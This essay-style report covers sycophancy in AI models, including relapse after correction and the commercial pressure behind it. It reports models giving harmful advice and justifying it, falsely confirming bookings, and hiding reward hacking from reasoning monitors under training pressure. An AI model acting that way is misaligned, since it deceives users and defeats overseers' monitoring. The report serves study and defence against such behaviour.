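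For therapy-style chats and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still became consistently harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through. For bookings and risky advice, the filter often didn't recognise the harm. A filter's accuracy on the current model's replies is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work over many rounds of training, because each round makes the replies it misses more common.

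Standard tests did no better. When Williams and colleagues ran their trained models on published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the scores often hardly changed, even when every simulated user had rewarded harm. When only 2% of users had rewarded it, the therapy model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data improved the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the correction had worked.

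The team recommends testing on the kinds of prompt used in training, because other prompts may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour. Language models used as judges could identify the blatant harm on those prompts but missed some of the subtler harm. Only the developer has the training prompts, so an outside auditor can't run this test without the developer's help.

Asking the model did not help either. When the researchers let a trained model reason privately before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice in that reasoning as good for the user, although they had never trained it on its reasoning. When they asked it to explain a harmful reply afterwards, it usually defended the reply as harmless.

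### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues chose what their simulated users would reward, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how common the feedback is. They call their risky-advice setup unrealistic because users who took the harmful action always had a good experience. But they argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users give feedback like this. For an assistant with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be 10 million people.

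This is a good answer to doubts about the number of vulnerable users, but other conditions in the experiment made harm easier to learn. The vulnerable users were recognisable from the text and reliably rewarded harm. Real ratings are much rarer and noisier, and developers normally combine them with other rewards that may discourage the harm.

Evidence from real people supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. It includes the ratings of Claude conversations discussed earlier and a user study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to persuade raters that wrong answers were right.

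The models tested are also far less capable than current assistants. The team got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, after less tuning of the training settings. Current assistants may have more robust safety training, but they may also be better at working out from a few messages who will reward flattery. Williams and colleagues have published their code, so a developer could run the experiment on its own model without involving real users, and vary both the share of vulnerable users and the weight given to feedback.

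### What happens when training acts on the reasoning

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can monitor this text. If a model writes that the user is wrong but will like hearing agreement, the monitor can flag the reply. Such a remark is easier to recognise than insincere agreement in a fluent answer.

This works only if training does not act directly on the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run in which training pressure did act on it directly. Google analysed the run to estimate the effect of this pressure and found that the model left more of its reward hacking unmentioned.

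| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for those words would have shown a large improvement while the problem got worse. If the features in the second row track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the beginning, and the number of silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46.

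In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning hacking. But the first run was small and, according to Google, "not part of any production model", so these figures do not describe how Gemini 4 Argon behaves.

The result fits an earlier finding in OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, which reported that strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning can leave reward hacking in place but hidden. Even an ordinary KL penalty may have a similar effect. Researchers at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared two runs, one with a KL penalty and one without, in which models learned to exploit flaws in a coding task after instructions not to. Only the model trained with the penalty did so with reasoning that didn't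 match its actions. This may be because the penalty keeps the reasoning close to that of the reference model, which would seldom discuss cheating. Two runs are too few to establish this.

None of these studies was about flattery, but a developer who penalised every mention of pleasing the user could easily get the same result. It is safer to base the reward on the answer and use the reasoning only for monitoring. Even then, a developer who keeps changing the reward until the reasoning looks clean is training on the reasoning indirectly.

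### Why a corrected model can relapse

Even if the developer has checked for other forms of the behaviour and found none, further training may bring it back faster than it would produce it in a model that never had it. Most of the evidence comes from studies of safety training, in which researchers train a model to refuse harmful requests and then test how easily further training undoes the refusals.

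Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. A pretrained model resists changes to its behaviour, and if training does change it, training in the opposite direction makes the model rebound towards its pretrained behaviour. In their experiments, performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly at first, then much more slowly as the model approached its pretrained state. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

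"Language Models Resist Alignment" explains the loss of alignment under further training by the relative sizes of the datasets. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so the paper uses compression to measure how well a model has learned a dataset. It proves that when a model is trained on a little new data, its compression of each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 1,000 times as large as the alignment data, alignment deteriorates very roughly 1,000 times as fast as what the model learned in pretraining. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

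The proof ignores the order of training, treating the model as if it had learned all the data together, and it assumes a particular distribution for the data. It also predicts a return to pretrained behaviour, which isn't necessarily sycophantic. Elasticity should help the correction if feedback has made a model more flattering than its pretrained version, but it works against the correction if the pretrained version was more flattering. A developer therefore needs to test how sycophantic the base model is, using prompts suited to a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

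Relapse doesn't require harmful data or user feedback. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two safety-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples of following instructions. The table shows how often harmful requests then succeeded, depending on how the team chose the examples:

| Examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
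| Before training | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Chosen at random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Middling gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |

An example's gradient measures how strongly it would change the weights. The examples with the largest gradients were often questions with very short answers, which differed sharply from the models' wordy style. Training on them moved the models closer to their pretrained versions. Some of the drift that developers blame on users may therefore come from routine updates. Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients takes little effort and reduces this drift, although the study measured refusals, not sycophancy.

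### Driving and rebound forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, divide the effect of a training step into two parts. Let a be the share of a model's responses that are aligned, which here could mean free of sycophancy. In a simplified version that ignores similarities between different words, the change in a is proportional to

a × (1 − a) × (driving force + rebound force)

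driving force = overlap of the training data with the model's aligned responses − overlap with its misaligned ones

rebound force = (1 − a) × narrowness of the misaligned responses − a × narrowness of the aligned ones

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities within each group. It is 1 if the model always gives the same response and 0.1 if it gives each of ten responses with equal probability.

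Suppose 90% of responses are aligned, the misaligned ones are spread equally over four possibilities, and the new training data overlaps with neither group, so the driving force is zero. If the aligned responses are all the same stock phrase, the rebound force is 0.1 × 0.25 − 0.9 × 1, or −0.875. If they are spread equally over ten phrases, it is −0.065, about a thirteenth as strong. On this account, a correction that teaches a model one standard sentence of disagreement will wear off much sooner than one that teaches many ways to disagree.

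The rebound force acts only during further training. When the training data exactly matches what the model already writes, the two forces cancel and the model doesn't change. The rebound force also works in both directions, so a mostly misaligned model should be easy to pull back.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on three models with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, using up to three stages of training:

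1. Train the model towards a behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.
2. Train it in the opposite direction.
3. Train it towards the original behaviour again.

In the second stage, models quickly returned to their starting level, regardless of how long the first stage had lasted. This differs slightly from Ji and colleagues' claim that more deeply aligned models revert faster. Models trained to misbehave also recovered within a few steps of training on harmless data. As predicted, when models started from the same score, those trained on narrower safety data lost their safety faster, even when the new data was unrelated to safety.

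The third stage is the most relevant to repeated correction. The team started it with versions of the model that scored as close as possible to the score before any of this training, so by that measure the first stage had no detectable lasting effect. Yet the longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the model relearned the behaviour. The same pattern appeared for safety, misbehaviour, and writing positive or negative film reviews. Huang and colleagues call it the rehearsal priming effect.

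Several rounds of flattering feedback followed by a correction resemble the first two stages, and the next round of feedback resembles the third. If priming carries over, sycophancy will return faster after each correction, even though the score is the same and users haven't changed. The simple models in earlier sections can't represent this effect, because their next step depends only on the current gap and the stored correction, not on what the weights retain from earlier rounds. Priming should also help the developer, since the model will relearn the correction faster too. Which effect is larger has to be measured, and the answer could differ between behaviours.

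The experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example responses, and the theorem behind the two forces covers only that method. Huang and colleagues did not measure the forces directly or train on user feedback. Their work is good evidence that small models can score the same despite having different training histories, and a reason to test whether this also happens in a deployed assistant.

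### Separating continuing feedback from what the model retains

When sycophancy returns after a correction, users may still be rewarding it, or the corrected model may relearn it unusually quickly. A developer can tell these causes apart with four training runs, using two models with the same sycophancy score. One is the corrected model, and the other is a clean model that never went through the training rounds that taught flattery. The clean model could be an older checkpoint or a restart from the base model, adjusted if necessary until the scores match.

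The developer trains one copy of each model on the usual user feedback. A second copy of each gets the same prompts and the same amount of training, but with a reward that does not favour sycophancy, perhaps from independent raters. Suppose both models agree with false claims 5% of the time at the start. These invented results show the rise in log odds, with the final rate in brackets:

| | Neutral reward | User feedback |
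|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.05 (5.2%) | 0.40 (7.3%) |
| Corrected model | 0.15 (5.8%) | 0.70 (9.6%) |

The corrected model's relapse of 0.70 then has four parts:

- Any further training adds 0.05, as the clean model shows under the neutral reward.
- User feedback adds 0.35, the difference between the clean model's two results.
- What the corrected model retains adds 0.10 even under the neutral reward.
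- The remaining 0.20 is priming. Feedback raises the corrected model by 0.55, compared with 0.35 for the clean one.

In this example, the developer should change the reward first. Replacing the feedback with the neutral reward would leave a rise of 0.15, while switching to the clean model but keeping the feedback would leave 0.40. If the corrected model had risen by 0.60 under the neutral reward, more work on the reward would achieve little, and restarting from the clean model would be better.

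The clean model is essential because any capable model can learn to flatter if training rewards it. Fast relearning therefore shows that something has survived only if the clean model learns more slowly. The neutral runs serve as a similar control, because harmless training also weakened the models that Bach and colleagues tested.

The larger differences are fairly easy to measure. Telling 7.3% from 9.6% takes about 2,300 conversations per model, but telling 5.2% from 5.8% takes over 20,000. Training all four copies for longer would make the smaller differences easier to detect. Two training runs can also produce different results by chance, so the developer should repeat each one a few times, as Huang and colleagues did with three random seeds. After the test, the developer should delete the copies trained on feedback instead of correcting them for release, because they have now been trained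 further in the behaviour.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Developers may eventually be able to use it to find out whether thumbs-up ratings, return visits or some other part of the reward caused a relapse.

### A checklist of tests

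A developer who wants to know whether a correction has worked could run these tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Score the model with a second detector that nobody has used for training, filtering or choosing between candidates. If the usual detector shows an improvement and this one doesn't, the behaviour has probably changed form.
2. Ask people to read a few hundred of the replies that earned the highest training reward, without telling them what to look for. New forms of the behaviour are most likely to appear there.
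3. Send the same requests from pairs of invented users who differ only in their background, such as how dependent or how confident they seem. Compare the replies within each pair, not just the averages.
4. Test on recent training prompts, with any user profile or stored memory included, as well as on public benchmarks. Give outside auditors access to these prompts.
5. Where possible, check what the model tells users against records of what it did. A booking log would have exposed the false confirmations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Also count how often users abandon a task after the model discourages them.
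6. Monitor the written reasoning but keep it out of the reward. Look for cases in which the result shows a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention.
7. After a major correction, run the four-way relapse test on copies of the model.
8. Treat the behaviour as gone only if the first six tests reveal no other form of it, every group of users is within the limit, and the corrected model relapses no faster than the clean one. If the clean model also becomes sycophantic under user feedback, keep the correction in place, because the push is still there.

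## Keeping the target fixed when users and revenue favour the behaviour

A developer can run all of these tests and the model can still drift, because someone has to decide what score is good enough. When an assistant becomes less warm, some users complain and others cancel their subscriptions, and the people who set the target hear about it. So while the developer corrects the model to match the target, a second feedback loop lets users and revenue influence the target itself and how hard the developer works to reach it.

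### How a moving target hides the behaviour

Suppose users prefer a model with 5 points of sycophancy, and each round of feedback moves the model a tenth of the way there. The developer starts with a target of 0 and corrects the model so that it always matches the current target. But the company loses users because the model is less sycophantic than they like, so each round the developer raises the target by a twentieth of the remaining distance to 5 points.

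| Round | Points above the original target | Gap from the current target | Correction in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 0 | 0.02 |

The measured gap is always zero, yet the model ends up close to where it would have settled without correction. The correction also shrinks over time, so a developer who recorded both the gap and the correction might conclude that users had stopped preferring flattery. With the target fixed at 0, the developer would have had to remove 0.5 points in every round indefinitely.

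Weakening the correction is easier to notice than moving the target, because it widens the measured gap. In the earlier example where the push fades as the behaviour grows, cutting the correction strength from 0.25 to 0.1 raises the residual from 1.4 to 2.5 points. Developers can make a moved target just as visible by reporting every score against both the original target and the current one.

Some changes of target are justified. If the first target made the model contradict users who were right, the developer should change it. No one can tell from the scores whether the reason for a change is good or merely convenient, so it matters whether the developer gave the reason before seeing them.

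### ChatGPT's tone after April 2025

OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT after the April 2025 rollback is the best-documented case of the outer loop. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), system prompts have less effect than changes in training, so the company trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic. It scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

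The comparison was with the most recent GPT-4o, a version from after the rollback. The rollback therefore left sycophancy nearly three times as high as the level OpenAI reached about three months later by changing the training. This is the closest thing to a public measurement of what that correction left behind, although OpenAI published neither a target nor a score for the version it withdrew. (PCWPlus presented these figures as percentages of responses, but OpenAI describes them only as scores.)

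OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate models, describes a swift backlash from users who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 "stiff and robotic". OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. It then kept adjusting the tone of its newer models:

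| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 becomes "warmer and friendlier" |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant responds better to distress, and OpenAI's written standard discourages emotional reliance |
| 22 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational by default |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes "more measured and grounded in tone" |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
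| 3 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant gives fewer unnecessary caveats |
| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teaser phrases |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural in everyday conversation |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes "more fun to talk to" |

Most of these entries come from OpenAI's release notes. The last comes from *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to* (Gangwar, 2026).

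When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from the subscribers who had wanted it back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So a small group influenced the models everyone else used. The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o's manner, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers and had already changed its replacements in response to their feedback.

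### Overshoot, a new target or renewed drift?

The correction may have left GPT-5 less warm than OpenAI wanted but still too ready to agree with users. OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because people found it too formal, and in January 2026 it promised to address "overly cautious or preachy responses", which suggests the correction overshot in tone. It probably did not overshoot in agreement, because OpenAI planned to reduce sycophancy further from the 0.052 GPT-5 had reached, rather than let it rise back to the target.

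A legitimate change of target would raise warmth and leave false agreement unchanged. OpenAI said it had done this in August 2025, when it announced touches such as "Good question" and "Great start" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. A legitimate change fits the record best, but OpenAI gave no figures. It also compared the new personality only with the previous one, and a series of such comparisons can miss slow drift.

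Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* points out that OpenAI did not explain how praising users' messages differs from sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained that responses had started to include "Great question!" A developer could test whether this is flattery by checking if the phrase is as common after poor questions as after good ones.

Renewed drift would appear as a rising score on the same test over several versions, without any decision to raise it. No published series of scores shows such drift or rules it out. Of the changes in the table, five made ChatGPT warmer or easier to talk to, and three made it more careful or restrained. Either a target that followed users' wishes or ordinary product improvement could produce that pattern. Most likely, OpenAI overshot on tone and then deliberately chose a warmer target. It is unknown whether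 false agreement rose along with the warmth.

### Sycophancy scores from one model to the next

Scores from different tests can't show a trend, because one test may simply be harder than another. These comparisons each used the same test for every model:

| Test | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, fixed messages | GPT-4o, then two GPT-5 models | 0.145, then 0.052 and 0.040 |
| OpenAI, real traffic | GPT-4o, then the main GPT-5 model | Down 69% (free users) and 75% (paying users) |
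| Anthropic, automated audits | Claude Opus 4.1, then the Claude 4.5 models | Down 70–85% |
| Anthropic, relationship guidance | Claude Opus 4.6, then Opus 4.7 | Down by about half |

Sycophancy fell in all four comparisons, but it did not reach zero in OpenAI's fixed test, the only one with published levels for each model. None of the comparisons covers enough successive models to show whether sycophancy is still falling, has levelled off or has begun to rise. OpenAI's three scores are not from three successive releases, because the two GPT-5 models came out on the same day.

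OpenAI does not say whether it used the same grader to supply the training reward and to measure the improvement. The results on real traffic show that the improvement extends beyond the fixed messages, but if the grader was the same, neither set of results would reveal flattery that the grader misses.

Anthropic's audit scores show relative performance, according to a chart caption in its *Protecting the wellbeing of our users* (2026). A fall of 80% could therefore mean a fall from 50% of conversations to 10%, or from 1% to 0.2%. The company also ran Petri, an open-source testing tool, on other developers' models in November 2025, and the Claude 4.5 models did best. These results compare companies at one moment but don't show a trend.

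The same models did much worse on a harder test, in which Anthropic had them take over older conversations partway through to see whether they would correct course. Opus 4.5 did so appropriately only 10% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 37%. A model that rarely starts flattering someone may still go along with flattery that is already under way. Both kinds of test belong in a long-term series, since many users return to old conversations.

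Readers can't extend OpenAI's series with scores from later system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because the company's policies, graders and datasets change. OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance measure a related behaviour, using simulated users who try to draw the model into unhealthy conversations. GPT-6 Astra did better on these tests than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant did slightly worse than GPT-5.3 Instant, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't fill the gap in the sycophancy record, because a model can avoid encouraging dependence and still agree with a false claim.

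### What outsiders can't infer from the scores

Even a long, consistent series of sycophancy scores would not show whether users still rewarded the behaviour, because the scores may stay low only while training penalises it. OpenAI has not disclosed how much weight it gave the sycophancy reward when training GPT-5, or whether it still used thumbs-up ratings as well.

Scores for individual models also may not reflect changes in what users see. GPT-5 includes a router, which selects the model that answers each message. OpenAI trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which responses they prefer and whether answers are correct. Suppose the router splits traffic equally between two models, one that agrees with false claims 4% of the time and one that does so 8% of the time. If users prefer the second model and the router learns to send it 80% of messages, the overall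 rate rises from 6% to 7.2%, although neither model has changed. Developers therefore need to test the whole product as well as each model in it.

### How strong is the commercial pressure?

One reason to expect strong pressure towards sycophancy is that people prefer it. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported on a study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues in which people rated sycophantic responses more highly and trusted them more. The researchers concluded that this "creates perverse incentives for sycophancy to persist", because the feature that does harm also increases engagement. The company also sees the engagement sooner than the harm. It can see more return visits within days of an update, while a user who took bad advice about a relationship may never connect the outcome with the assistant.

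The outer loop has also changed how long models think before answering. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company reduced thinking time for some of its models in January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. Speed is a real benefit, so the change isn't wrong in itself. But a company that lets user preference set the balance between speed and quality could easily let it set the balance between frankness and comfort too. OpenAI apparently did so when it launched the April 2025 update despite its testers' doubts.

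Companies also face pressure to curb the behaviour. Attorneys general from 44 states signed a letter about the harm chatbots do to children and teenagers (Georgetown Law, 2025). Executives may also see the danger. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, wrote in a passage quoted by TIME that if she could edit her husband's traits, she might make him always agree with her, and that this would clearly be a bad idea. OpenAI also cut teaser phrases that presumably kept some people reading, and it retired GPT-4o knowing that this would upset some users. But few people were choosing GPT-4o by then, so retiring it is weak evidence that the company would accept a large loss of users.

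It is also unclear how much revenue flattery brings in. Naveed and Fain's participants penalised the accuracy-first assistant but did not reward extra sycophancy, which suggests that the commercial pressure may be mostly to avoid coldness. If so, a company could meet much of that pressure without letting the assistant agree with false claims. Customers who stay for months could respond differently, though.

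### Can an assistant be warm without agreeing?

An assistant can sympathise with someone after an argument with a friend and still point out that the friend had a reasonable complaint. People who want sympathy don't necessarily want the assistant to leave out the friend's side.

Warmth and false agreement are harder to separate in training. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that Anthropic partly blames sycophancy in personal guidance on training Claude to be helpful and empathetic. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of the others. Anthropic also attributed the poor results on its older conversations to a trade-off between warmth and reducing sycophancy.

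That trade-off may not be fixed. To improve Opus 4.7, Anthropic identified the situations in which Claude tended to be sycophantic about relationships and generated training examples from them. Opus 4.7's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and it improved in other areas too. This suggests that developers can correct false agreement with narrow, well-chosen data instead of making the model generally colder. To confirm this, developers would also have to show that users found Opus 4.7 just as warm.

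Most of the user studies described earlier did not vary warmth and agreement separately, so they can't show whether a warm assistant that disagreed would do as well as one that agreed.

A developer could find out with four versions of an assistant: warm or cool in tone, and either agreeing with users' mistakes or correcting them. Suppose users gave these average ratings out of five:

| | Agrees with mistakes | Corrects mistakes |
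|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Cool | 3.7 | 3.2 |

In this invented example, people prefer warm correction to cool agreement, so the developer can be honest and still please them. Warmth also reduces the reward for agreeing with mistakes from 0.5 points to 0.2, but training on these ratings would still push the assistant towards false agreement. If real results looked like this, the developer should raise the target for warmth, leave the target for agreement alone and keep correcting.

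### Ways to hold the target

The first step is to publish the target, so that outsiders can see any change and object to it. OpenAI's public Model Spec is a partial example, since outsiders can compare its versions. An update in October 2025 added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, and the company announced other changes in September and December of that year. But a phrase such as "not flattery" is easy to reinterpret. A standard is harder to reinterpret if it comes with a fixed set of test conversations, a grading guide and a maximum rate for the behaviour.

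Outside measurement makes it harder to redefine success after the fact. Georgetown Law called for clear, consistent criteria and for measurements over time that let the public judge whether harms are declining. Independent testers could provide these if they kept some prompts secret and ran the same test on every release. They would also need access to older versions for comparison. OpenAI allowed this for a time by keeping GPT-4o available to software developers after removing it from ChatGPT, but testers can't make new comparisons once a company withdraws a model completely.

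Tests eventually need replacing, and a replacement can make new scores impossible to compare with earlier ones. Running the new test on an old model as well solves this. Suppose lower scores are better and last year's model scored 5 on the old test. If it scores 9 on the new test and this year's model scores 8, the new model has improved, even though 8 looks worse than 5. Without the old model's score on the new test, the developer could attribute any increase to the new test being harder.

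The people who set a company's limit for sycophancy should not also be responsible for growth. In April 2025, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone could raise concerns about the update but could not stop it. A growth team should be able to propose a higher limit, since it may have noticed a real problem, but it should have to do so in writing, with reasons, before anyone tests the next model. A separate team would then decide, and would keep reporting scores against the old limit for at least a year. This won't remove commercial pressure, because both teams report to the same executives, but it creates a record that a board or regulator can check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* suggests they ask how the company keeps measures of accuracy separate from measures of user satisfaction during training.

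The team that sets the limit also needs to know what users are complaining about. Independent raters could read a few hundred complaints with the conversations behind them, and sort the complaints by whether the assistant's answer was cold, wrong, or correct but unwelcome. Complaints about coldness are a reason to change the tone, and complaints about errors are a reason to improve accuracy. If the answer was correct and the user didn't like it, the complaint is no reason to raise the limit on agreement.

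Letting people choose the tone can reduce the pressure to change the default. ChatGPT now offers styles such as "Friendly" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm, so OpenAI can satisfy people who want a warmer assistant without making it warmer for everyone. However, a warmth control could also increase false agreement. The developer should run the sycophancy test at every setting and apply the same limit to the warmest one, because the people who choose it may be the most likely to reward flattery.
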